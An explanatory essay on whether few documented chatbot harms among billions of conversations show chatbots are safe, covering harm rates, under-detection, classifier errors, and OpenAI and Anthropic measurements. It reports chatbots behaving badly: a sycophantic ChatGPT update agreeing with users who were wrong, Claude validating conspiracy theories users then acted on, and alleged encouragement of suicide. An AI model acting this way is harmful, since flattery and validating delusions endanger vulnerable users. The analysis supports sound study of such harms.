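# How often chatbots seriously harm people: what few documented cases among billions of conversations show

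## The argument from few documented harms

Some people have died by suicide, harmed someone else or lost touch with reality after talking with a chatbot, and relatives, doctors or journalists have linked the harm to those conversations. Such cases are few compared with the number of people who use chatbots. Some observers conclude from this that chatbots seldom do serious harm, and some also credit the companies' safety work.

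### The scale of use

On September 29, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave the latest user figure in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), a "collective 1.2B weekly users". That number probably includes more than ChatGPT users. CTV News reported that when OpenAI announced its first billion active users earlier in the year, the company was describing everyone its models reached.

Figures for messages are older. A compilation by Panto puts ChatGPT's traffic at 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. Voronoi, drawing on an OpenAI usage study, gives about 2.6 billion a day for the same period, which is nearly the same rate. OpenAI seems to have published nothing newer, as Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* still lists "more than 2.5 billion" a day as the latest official number. Traffic has very likely grown since then. ChatGPT has more users, and in a sample of accounts opened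 between October 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

### Basic terms

A serious harm is a death, a serious injury, self-harm, a psychiatric emergency such as psychosis that requires hospital care, or comparable lasting damage to a person. A documented harm is a serious harm that someone has linked to a chatbot in a public record, such as a news report, lawsuit, medical case report or database of AI incidents. One example is the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach", and OpenAI denies responsibility (Tuquero 2025, PolitiFact). His death counts as documented because the lawsuit links it to ChatGPT, whether or not a court ever confirms the link.

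Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur over a stated time, counted in messages, conversations or users (for example, 18 billion messages a week). The harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure, and it means little without its unit. Suppose 10 out of a million users come to serious harm in a year. The rate is 1 per 100,000 users per year. If each user sends 1,000 messages that year, the rate is also 1 per 100 million messages, which sounds a thousand times safer even though the same 10 people were harmed.

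The background rate is how often a harm occurs in a population, whether or not chatbots play a part. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that roughly 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week, so if 10% of them use ChatGPT, about 1,500 are users. The World Health Organization's figure of 720,000 suicides a year works out to slightly fewer, nearly 14,000 a week. Altman's estimate assumes that users die by suicide about as often as everyone else, and it would be large even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

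Attributable harm is harm that would not have happened without the chatbot. Altman's 1,500 would include both users who would have died anyway and users who died because a chatbot's encouragement moved them from thinking about suicide to attempting it. Only the second group counts as attributable deaths, and his calculation can't show how large either group is. His comment, "We probably didn't save their lives", was about deaths that a better reply might have prevented, which is a separate question.

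### Who makes the argument

The best-known appeal to scale came in a public quarrel between Altman and Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and whose company makes the rival chatbot Grok. On January 20, 2026, Musk shared a post on X alleging that ChatGPT had caused nine deaths, five of them suicides, since 2022, and added, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT." According to NDTV (2026), Altman replied within hours, "Almost a billion people use it," and said some of them "may be in very fragile mental states". He called the cases tragic and complicated, then wrote of Tesla's driver-assistance system that "apparently more than 50 people have died from crashes related to Autopilot."

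One could infer from Altman's reply, though he did not say so, that a handful of deaths among people in crisis need not show that the product is dangerous, because many people out of a billion will be in crisis whatever the product does. Landymore, in *Sam Altman Lets Loose About AI Psychosis*, took the reply in much this way and objected that Altman was treating the toll as an unavoidable result of popularity.

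The comparison with Autopilot adds little. Altman compared two raw counts without giving the miles driven or the hours of conversation behind them. The car figure is also unsettled, since NDTV cites a 2024 report that linked Autopilot to nearly 1,000 crashes and more than two dozen deaths. A fatal crash leaves a wreck and usually a police file, whereas the conversations before a suicide may sit unread on a phone, so there is no reason to think that the same share of cases goes uncounted in both. TechRadar's *It is genuinely hard; we need to protect vulnerable users* (2026) adds that traffic rules apply to both human and automated drivers, while no comparable authority sets rules for how a chatbot should answer a teenager in crisis.

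In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* described conversations that raise safety concerns, such as those involving psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, as "extremely rare", although the company's own estimates implied that more than a million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) contrasted "hundreds of millions of safe interactions" a day with "much rarer cases" that call for caution. Both statements concern how often users show signs of danger. Even if such signs are rare, that does not establish that conversations rarely leave someone worse off.

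*Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense* (Masley, 2025) gives the best numerical version of this argument. Masley, a self-described critic of AI, was answering press stories about people who had come to believe that ChatGPT was God. About 24 million people have schizophrenia and 40 million have bipolar disorder. Using published estimates of how many such patients have religious delusions, Masley calculated that up to 18 million people, or 1 in 444 of the world's population, are especially prone to them. If a billion people use chatbots every week, and they resemble everyone else, then 2.25 million of them are in that group. Masley assumed that 10,000 users, or 1 in 100,000, think a chatbot is divine. Fewer than 1 in 200 of the prone users would have to work a chatbot into their delusions to account for all 10,000 cases, even if chatbots caused none of them.

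Masley compares chatbots with YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which each have more than a billion weekly users. Nobody would be astonished, he argues, to learn that a few thousand people believe God is addressing them through YouTube's recommendations. One might object that a chatbot talks back and can seem like a single authoritative mind. Masley answers that finding a community of conspiracy theorists through Google takes much less effort than getting ChatGPT to agree with one.

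Masley acknowledges that the essay's inputs are very rough guesses, and a headline prompted the figure of 10,000, so the rate of 1 in 100,000 is an illustration rather than a measurement. The essay's explanation of the timing is more doubtful. Reports of chatbot delusions multiplied in April and May 2025, and Masley suggests this was because ChatGPT's weekly users doubled at around that time. But that April OpenAI also withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users even when they were badly wrong. A count of cases cannot separate the effect of the update from the effect of having more users. Having many vulnerable users also does not show that ChatGPT is harmless, since they are the people an agreeable chatbot could most easily push into an episode. Platformer describes the open question as how far chatbots trigger or worsen such conditions, which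 the background rate alone cannot answer.

Others also estimate that cases are rare, but more cautiously. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander estimates the yearly incidence of "AI psychosis", a loose name for delusions that develop around chatbot use, at between 1 in 10,000 on a broad definition and 1 in 100,000 on a strict one. The newsletter article *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* concludes that the condition has affected "very few people as far as anyone knows", an important qualification. It also quotes Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, who considers troubling cases rare and more likely in people with existing mental illness. But Pierre says there is also evidence of trouble in people with no such history, typically after they spend many hours with a chatbot instead of sleeping or seeing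 other people. This is a problem for Masley's calculation, which assumes that all the cases come from people who were already prone.

Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* makes a historical version of the argument. It recalls that families sued Ozzy Osbourne in 1985 and Judas Priest in 1990 over songs, the makers of the game *EverQuest* in 2002, and Netflix in 2021 over a television series, each time blaming the work for a suicide. Such suits generally failed, partly on free-speech grounds and partly because the families could not show causation. On this view, chatbots are the latest object of an old fear, and grieving people naturally look for something to blame. But chatbots compose private replies to people in distress, which songs, games and shows do not. Courts may also depart from the pattern. Stuff (2026) noted that a Los Angeles jury recently found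 Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that led to a user's mental distress. Freethink's most useful proposal is that people should decide in advance what evidence would persuade them that chatbots are, or are not, a problem, a demand that applies equally to anyone who says that safety work has succeeded.

### The steps and the evidence for each

None of these people makes the whole case alone. Assembled from its parts, it runs as follows:

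1. Exposure is vast.
2. Documented harms are few.
3. Documented harms roughly track actual harms.
4. So the harm rate is low.
5. The rate is low because of safety work.

Company usage figures are enough to show that chatbot use is vast, but total use may not be the right denominator for a rate of harm. A request for a recipe carries almost no risk. If serious harm occurs mainly among people in crisis, or among those who talk to a chatbot for hours a day, then the relevant exposure is far smaller than 18 billion messages a week, and the same number of harms gives a much higher rate.

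News reports, lawsuits, medical case reports and incident databases have documented few chatbot harms so far. A research team writing in Stuff examined 71 news articles from around the world, which described 36 cases of mental health crisis, including suicides, psychiatric admissions and psychosis-like experiences.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that documented harms track actual ones, which defenders seldom argue for. The record can err in either direction. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* complains that coverage reduces suicide to a single explanation and casts the chatbot as the cause. If so, some documented harms cannot be attributed to chatbots. Other harms may never reach a reporter or a lawyer. Nine alleged deaths in about three years are very few beside Altman's estimate that 1,500 users die by suicide every week. A defender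 can take this gap as a sign that chatbots seldom contribute, but the same gap would appear if families and coroners rarely looked at chat histories. Hospital records, surveys, reports to authorities and the companies' own measurements of live conversations can help decide between these readings because they do not depend on press coverage.

Whether the resulting harm rate is low depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how it compares with background rates. Studies of long-term use also matter, because harm may build up over many conversations that each look harmless. A low rate can still mean that many people are harmed. If the rate were 1 in 100,000 among 1.2 billion users, 12,000 people would be harmed.

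The remaining explanation is safety work, which takes two main forms. Safety training adjusts the model itself so that it tends to respond well, for example by declining to give dangerous details and pointing a suicidal user towards a crisis line. Live safeguards operate around the model while people use it. For example, OpenAI routes sensitive conversations to safer models, lets parents receive alerts, and keeps short notes of warning signs that the chatbot can use in later conversations.

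On October 14, 2025, Altman wrote in a post that Tuquero quotes that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would be able to relax its restrictions safely in most cases. This conclusion has practical consequences because a company that believes its safeguards have solved the problem may loosen them. Before-and-after comparisons and direct tests of the safeguards could support the claim, but a low count of harms alone cannot. If chatbots hardly ever cause delusions, few cases would appear with or without the safeguards. Masley explains the same low count without crediting safety work, and regards most attempts to protect users from delusion as paternalistic.

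## What the arithmetic allows

Whether few documented harms mean few actual harms depends on the detection share, the fraction of actual harms that end up documented. It is one of three factors behind any count of cases:

documented harms = exposure × harm rate × detection share

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents mixes the same three factors: how much people use AI systems, how often a given amount of use does harm, and how readily anyone notices and reports it. Dividing the count by the amount of use removes only the first. The result is still the harm rate multiplied by the share of harms that are noticed and reported, and many combinations of the two give the same result. For the same amount of use, a harm rate of 1 in a million with every case publicly recorded produces as many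 documented harms as a rate of 1 in 1,000 with one case in 1,000 recorded.

### A hypothetical year

*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), reports 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week, excluding business accounts. That amounts to 936 billion a year. If 50 serious harms from one such year reached the public record, a number chosen only for illustration, there would be about 1 documented harm per 19 billion messages.

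If the 50 documented cases are all the serious harms that occurred, the harm rate is also 1 in 19 billion. If only 1 in 1,000 harms is documented, the same 50 cases mean that 50,000 people were seriously harmed, or about 1 in 16,000 of the roughly 800 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in late 2025. The estimate depends much more on the share of harms that are documented than on chance. Chance could easily turn an expected 50 cases into 40 or 60, but lowering the documented share from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the estimated harm by 100.

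Moderate losses at each step between a chatbot harm and a public database could reduce the share detected to 1 in 1,000. Drug-safety analysts sometimes multiply their observed cases by up to 10 to allow for under-reporting, according to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, which here would give only 500 harms. But Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that a chatbot harm must pass before it enters a database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that an AI system played a part, make a record that survives, and pass it to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the cases pass each filter, 1 in 64 gets through all six. If slightly under a third pass each filter, about 1 in 1,000 does. The real losses are unknown, and some filters may stop almost nothing (few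 deaths go unnoticed).

The formula also counts every documented harm as genuine. If a chatbot had no real part in 20 of the 50 cases, the estimate falls from 50,000 to 30,000. Such errors change the estimate only modestly unless nearly all of the documented cases are mistaken.

Counts are more useful for tracking change, because if the share of harms that gets detected stays the same, it cancels out when one year is divided by another. If exposure triples while documented harms double, the harm rate has fallen by a third, whatever that share is. Mengesha and colleagues made a similar comparison using company and survey figures instead of case counts. They estimated that US conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them,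 rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of bad replies therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, while their number grew by two thirds.

Both totals of bad replies are probably too high, because the estimate applies failure rates that OpenAI measured on "challenging" conversations to all conversations on the subject. A bad reply is also not a serious harm in itself. After allowing for uncertainty in their inputs, Mengesha and colleagues estimated only a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per use fell.

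We also can't assume that the share of chatbot harms that gets detected has stayed the same. In *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) warn that media attention and litigation can stimulate reports and mislead analysts. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death could have had that effect, since it gave other families a reason to look through a relative's chat history. A jump in documented cases after August 2025 would not by itself show that harm had increased.

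### The choice of unit

The table describes the same hypothetical year in different units, which give very different impressions. The last column assumes that one harm in 1,000 reaches the public record, and the bottom row assumes that every harm happens to a user who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent.

| Unit | Exposure in the year | 50 documented harms | 50,000 actual harms |
|---|---|---|---|
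| Message | 936 billion | 1 in 19 billion | 1 in 19 million |
| Conversation | 312 billion | 1 in 6.2 billion | 1 in 6.2 million |
| User | 800 million | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 16,000 |
| At-risk user | 1.2 million to 62 million | 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 24 to 1 in 1,200 |

The conversation row assumes three user messages per conversation, a rough figure from *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which analyzes a public collection of chatbot conversations called WildChat. Among the 20 most frequent topics, conversations on tutoring and on health and self-care were the longest, averaging 3.13 turns. The average over all topics is presumably lower, so the true number of conversations may be higher than 312 billion.

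The rate of harm also depends on what counts as one conversation. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) counted 263,008 ChatGPT conversations in a sample of household browsing, or 409,133 sessions if a return to the same conversation after more than an hour counts as a new session. For the same number of harms, the rate per session would be more than a third lower than the rate per conversation.

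The at-risk row starts from OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users* puts the number at 1.2 million a week, or 0.15% of users. Such signs appeared in 0.05% of messages, or 9 million. The percentage is lower for messages because one message with these signs is enough to count a user, even if the user's other messages that week show none.

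The number of different people in the group over a year is unknown. It would be 1.2 million if the same people showed these signs every week and 62 million if the group were entirely new each week. Neither extreme is realistic, but even with 62 million people in the group, their risk would be about 13 times the average user's.

The user row has a similar weakness. More people use ChatGPT over a year than in any one week, and counting them all would lower the rate per user. That rate is still closer to what a parent needs when deciding whether a teenager should have an account, while a rate per message is more useful to an engineer looking for faulty replies.

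### Risk over many conversations

Let p be the chance that one conversation leads to serious harm. The chance that it does not is 1 − p. If conversations are independent, meaning that what happens in one has no bearing on the next, the chance of getting through n of them unharmed is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p = 1 in 100,000 and a user has ten conversations a day for a year, then n = 3,650 and the result is about 3.6%, or 1 user in 28.

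A p of 1 in 100,000 is much too high for an average conversation, since it would produce about 3 million harms a year over 312 billion conversations. In the hypothetical year with 50,000 harms, p is 1 in 6.2 million, and someone who has ten conversations a day has a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,700. The 1 in 100,000 figure makes more sense as the risk per conversation for a person already in difficulty.

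Independence also describes chatbot use poorly. Someone in crisis on Monday is likely to be in crisis on Tuesday, and a chatbot with a memory can carry a mistaken belief from one conversation into the next. If harm builds up gradually, p starts close to zero and rises, so an estimate from a user's first few weeks would be too low for the following year. The European Commission allows for this in its guideline on product information for medicines. It normally asks for side-effect frequencies over a representative period, such as a week or a year, but warns that this may not be appropriate if the hazard increases over time.

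Dependence can also make the formula overstate the risk. Suppose 1 user in 100,000 is so vulnerable that any conversation would do serious harm, and everyone else is immune. The average risk is then 1 in 100,000 for a first conversation and the same over 3,650 conversations, because further conversations don't harm the immune users. In general, the chance of at least one harm can't exceed the sum of the chances for each conversation, which here is 3.65%. An average p of 1 in 100,000 is compatible with a yearly risk anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 3.65%, and the independent case is very near the top of that range.

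### Risk concentrated in a few users

Suppose that 1% of the 800 million users suffer 90% of the 50,000 hypothetical harms. Their risk is 1 in 178 a year, while everyone else's is about 1 in 158,000. The overall average, 1 in 16,000, is far from either group's risk. Drug side effects can also fall mainly on patients of a certain age or with a certain illness, and Hammad and colleagues caution that an average over all patients can mask such differences.

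Exposure is uneven even among ordinary users. In the four-week trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent an average of 5.32 minutes a day on ChatGPT, with individual averages ranging from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes. If every minute carried the same risk, the heaviest user would have faced about 27 times the risk of the lightest. The gap would be wider if the risk per minute grows with longer use.

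Risk probably varies by topic too. Chatterji and colleagues classified only 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role play. If all 50,000 harms arose in those two categories, the rate there would be about 1 in 430,000 messages, some 40 times the average. This is only a rough guide to which conversations are dangerous, because a conversation about schoolwork can turn to despair, and the classified sample excluded users who gave their age as under 18.

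The average harm rate can also fall without anyone becoming safer. Suppose ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users to 1.2 billion, OpenAI's latest figure, entirely by adding people who ask it for recipes. If 50,000 people were harmed in each year, the rate would fall from 1 in 16,000 users to 1 in 24,000, and the company could report a one-third improvement.

### When checks find no harm

If n trials produce no harm, we can be 95% confident that the harm rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the "rule of three", and it works well for more than about 30 trials. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever a published report gives a complication rate of zero.

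The rule comes from solving the accumulation formula for the harm rate. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the limit by finding the rate p at which n cases in a row without harm would have only a 5% chance of occurring, which gives (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when p is small, it is close to 3/n. The European Commission gives the example of a side effect that never appeared among 3,600 people, which puts the upper limit at 1 in 1,200.

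The rule works only if n counts trials in which someone looked for the harm and would have found it. If a year of 312 billion chatbot conversations produced no known case of some particular harm, 3/n would put the rate below 1 in 104 billion, but only if every conversation had been checked in that way. The European Commission counts only suitable studies, such as those that followed patients for long enough to detect the reaction. It also bars companies from basing frequencies on spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients send in on their own initiative. *Missing data as data* uses burglaries as an example. If 99% of a city's people answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglary is at least rare there, but the same result is much weaker evidence if only 10% answer.

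Conversations that nobody checked are like the residents who never answered. Suppose researchers took a random sample of 10,000 conversations, followed up with every user and found no serious harm. The upper limit on the rate of serious harm would be 1 in 3,300 conversations. At that rate, a full year of use could include more than 90 million harms. Lowering the limit to 1 in 6.2 million, the rate in the hypothetical year, would take about 19 million checked conversations with no serious harm found. Reading transcripts would not be enough, because a transcript ends before the user acts.

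The rule is of little use for suicide, even with perfect follow-up, because any group large enough to be informative would probably include suicides unrelated to chatbots, so researchers would need a comparison group.

Checks can also miss cases. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, on how to confirm that a parasitic disease has gone from a region, calculates expected true detections as the number of people tested × the prevalence × the sensitivity of the test. Sensitivity corresponds to the detection share here. The upper limit is 3/(n × detection share), so it doubles if a check catches only half of the harms. Even a small share is workable if someone has measured it. At a known share of 1 in 1,000, a year of 312 billion conversations without a documented case would still put the harm rate below about 1 in 100 million per conversation. If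 the share is unknown, the limit could be almost any value.

### When volume is good evidence

Heavy use with few documented cases is good evidence of safety when the harm is obvious, follows quickly and is easy to trace to the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells someone that a wild mushroom is safe to eat. The person is in hospital within a day or two, doctors ask what they ate and why, and the chatbot's answer is still on their phone. If half of such poisonings reached the public record, a year with no documented cases would give us 95% confidence that there had been no more than about six among all users. If one in 1,000 did, there could have been 3,000 poisonings in a year with no documented cases.

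Mengesha and colleagues expect public databases to capture acute, dramatic harms that clearly involve AI, especially when the victims are English speakers with the means to make themselves heard. They expect the databases to miss slow, subtle harms that are hard to attribute. Medical research has a similar gap. Loke, Price and Herxheimer advise in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) that clinical trials may provide good data on familiar, easily detected side effects but are unlikely to reveal new, rare or long-term ones. They add that researchers who actively look for side effects, for instance by taking patients through a checklist, find substantially more than researchers who wait for reports.

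Some harms linked to chatbots are easier to notice than others, but all are hard to count. A suicide is conspicuous, but the official record may not mention a chatbot. A delusion that grows over months is even harder to count because the person may not regard it as an illness, and by the time they see a doctor, the chatbot may be only one of several possible causes.

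## What companies measure in live conversations

Companies that run chatbots can search users' chat histories for signs of delusion or other trouble, including in people whose problems no doctor, relative, reporter or lawyer has noticed. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have each published results from such searches. Both estimated prevalence, the share of users, conversations or messages that show a given sign in a given period, but neither counted the people who came to serious harm.

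### OpenAI's estimates of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often three kinds of warning sign appeared in ChatGPT traffic.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thinking, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users covers only "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal ideation (thinking about suicide, with or without a plan). The share of users who showed any sign of suicidal thinking was therefore probably higher than 0.15%.

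The categories also have gaps. The psychosis figure covers possible emergencies, so it may exclude a user with an isolated delusion, which OpenAI classes as a less severe sign. The company did not estimate depression separately because its work on suicide already dealt with the most acute form. None of the three categories covers users who plan to hurt someone else.

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied the percentages to 800 million weekly users. About 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the other two groups had 1.2 million users each. Some users showed more than one kind of sign, so the total was at least 1.2 million but less than the sum of the three groups, which is just under 3 million.

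Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish updated data within six months or a year, but no newer percentages seem to have appeared. In August 2026, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* still used the 0.15% figure, multiplying it by 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week. The same calculation with 1.2 billion users gives 1.8 million. Both results assume that people who joined since October 2025 are in crisis as often as earlier users, but OpenAI had warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users changed.

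According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Unless OpenAI later searched old chats, it has no comparable estimate for the weeks in spring 2025 when ChatGPT was most sycophantic.

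All these percentages describe the state users were in, whatever caused it. The 0.15% would include someone who had been planning suicide for weeks before opening ChatGPT and who called a crisis line because of its reply. The percentages could also miss someone whom a chatbot slowly talked out of taking their medication, because that person might never write a message that fits any category. The share of users with suicidal intent could rise because ChatGPT was driving people to despair, or because people already in despair had come to trust it.

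Attachment is a partial exception, because people can become attached to ChatGPT only by using it. OpenAI's definition includes exclusive attachment at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. Such attachment may lead to serious harm but is not in itself serious harm.

Estimating harm from data on distress would require at least knowing how often ChatGPT answered badly. OpenAI reported that undesired responses, its term for replies that fall short of its own written standard, had become 65% to 80% less common, but it did not publish the rate in live traffic before or after the change. About 9 million messages a week show signs of suicidal thinking, so a 1% rate would mean 90,000 bad replies a week, and a 10% rate would mean 900,000.

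### Detection errors when cases are rare

Software has to pick out roughly 1 user in 700 to produce a figure like 0.15%. In a footnote, OpenAI described a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe conversations that are flagged. Catching a useful share of unsafe conversations means accepting some false alarms. The company compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

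Very small error rates can greatly change the estimate of how many users are affected. In an invented example, a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, flags 0.22% of users and catches 80% of the true cases. If it correctly clears 99.9% of unaffected users, the true prevalence is 0.15%, but if it clears 99.8%, the true prevalence is only 0.025%. The table gives the counts for a million users.

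| Per million users | 99.9% of unaffected users cleared | 99.8% of unaffected users cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Users flagged | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| True cases caught | 1,200 | 200 |
| True cases missed | 300 | 50 |
| All true cases | 1,500 | 250 |
| Precision | 55% | 9% |

The calculation subtracts the false alarms and then allows for the missed cases:

true prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

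If a classifier flags 0.22% of users, catches 80% of those who are suicidal, and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the estimated share of users who are suicidal is 0.12% divided by 79.9%, or 0.15%. That is 1.2 million of 800 million users. With a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, the share is 0.02% divided by 79.8%, or 0.025%, which is 200,000 users. With a rate of 0.22%, the classifier would flag 0.22% of users even if none of them were suicidal.

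Low recall makes an estimate too low. If OpenAI's classifier flagged 0.15% of users but caught only 40% of true cases and cleared 99.97% of unaffected users, the true prevalence would be 0.30%. OpenAI's estimates could therefore be too low as well as too high. The company did not publish the classifier's precision or recall, or explain whether 0.15% was the raw share of users flagged or a figure corrected for errors.

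False alarms also add up over a week. Going by the 2025 totals, the average user sent about 22 messages a week. If one flagged message is enough to flag a user, and the software flags 1 harmless message in 20,000, it will wrongly flag about 0.1% of users every week. For someone who sends 200 messages a week, the chance of being wrongly flagged is about 1%. Heavy users would then look more troubled than light users even if they were not.

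People can check for false alarms fairly easily by reading a sample of the flagged conversations. Among 1,000 flagged users, they would find about 545 true cases if the left-hand column of the table were correct and about 91 if the right-hand column were. Missed cases are much harder to find. In the left-hand column, 300 true cases are among the 997,800 users whom the software did not flag, so a reader would have to go through the conversations of about 3,300 of them, on average, to find one. If a team checked 1,000 unflagged users and found nothing, the upper limit on missed cases by the rule of three would be 0.3% of users, which is twice the prevalence OpenAI reported.

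These errors make trends hard to interpret. If the true prevalence stays at 0.025% but an improved classifier correctly clears 99.9% of unaffected users instead of 99.8%, the share of users flagged drops from 0.22% to 0.12%. A company could then report that distress had almost halved, even though only its classifier had changed. OpenAI acknowledged that its future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones.

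### OpenAI's report on teenagers

OpenAI published its first report on teen use on October 7, 2026. According to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and less than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping. In nearly half of the teen conversations with a break reminder, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

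These figures measure time, and a low average can hide a few very heavy users. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent 11 minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes. The real pattern is unclear because the story does not give the period in which a three-hour session had to occur, so the count could include users who had one such session in a year as well as those who had one every night.

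The figure for reminders has no comparison group, and many conversations end within five minutes of any given moment even without a reminder. To learn whether reminders work, OpenAI would have to withhold them from some teenagers at random and compare how long the two groups' conversations continued.

It is also unclear which teenagers the averages cover. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* describes ChatGPT for Teens, introduced in August 2026, as the default for accounts the company identifies as under 18. Testers for Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* registered accounts with adult ages and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after the testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. If the report identified teenagers the same way, it left out some who had registered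 as adults, and those teenagers may well use ChatGPT differently.

OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026) reported that in any one week, nearly 9 in 10 of ChatGPT's teenage users turn to it to learn, look something up, build a skill or get work done. This figure doesn't show how common distress is among teenage users, because a teenager who asks about algebra on Monday and self-harm on Thursday is counted in the 9 in 10.

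### Anthropic's study of Claude

OpenAI's prevalence figures describe users but not the replies they received. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined both users' messages and Claude's replies in 1.5 million consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic and two at outside institutions.

One measure is disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A conversation has reality distortion potential when the chatbot could leave the user with false beliefs. It has value judgment distortion potential when the user leaves moral questions to the chatbot, such as whether they are a good person. It has action distortion potential when the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their own values, for example by letting the chatbot write every message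 to a romantic partner.

Each form has four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. For reality distortion, the potential is mild if the chatbot fails to correct a wrong statistic, moderate if it validates a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user, or provides fabricated information. The severe level therefore includes some conversations in which the user has no delusion.

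The researchers also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and treatment of it as an authority. Vulnerability is severe when, for instance, a user is in acute crisis or there are imminent concerns for their safety.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations of negligible relevance, such as purely technical work. It also removed those in which users showed malicious intent, because the researchers held that a chatbot should not empower people to pursue harmful aims, so the study provides little information about users who set out to harm others. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for distortion in the remaining conversations. Where it rated that potential moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had been actualized,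 meaning that it had happened. Finally, software grouped similar conversations and summarized each group so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

The team compared the ratings with human labels on an evaluation set, and more than 95% were within one level of the human rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. It also counts a "severe" rating as agreement when a person chose "moderate", and such errors could noticeably inflate a category as small as "severe". The screening step kept almost 90% of conversations with any moderate or severe rating, so its losses were modest.

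Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. The other two forms were less common at the severe level, though each exceeded 1 in 10,000. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about 1 in 300 conversations. This rate should not be compared with OpenAI's 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent, because Anthropic counted conversations while OpenAI counted users in a week, and vulnerability is a much broader category.

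### Signs that distortion had occurred

Sharma and colleagues found actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, and actualized action distortion in 0.018%, or about 270. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude validated, then acted on them. Others sent messages that Claude drafted and later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". The model looked for actual distortion in conversations with moderate as well as severe potential, so the 0.048% is not a subset of the 0.076% with severe potential.

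The researchers consider these figures a likely lower bound. A user who acts on bad advice may not regret it until a month later and may never tell Claude, and a user who still holds a false belief has no reason to express regret. The researchers found no cases of actualized value judgment distortion, but they did not take this as evidence that there were none. People who have absorbed a chatbot's moral views may think they always held those views.

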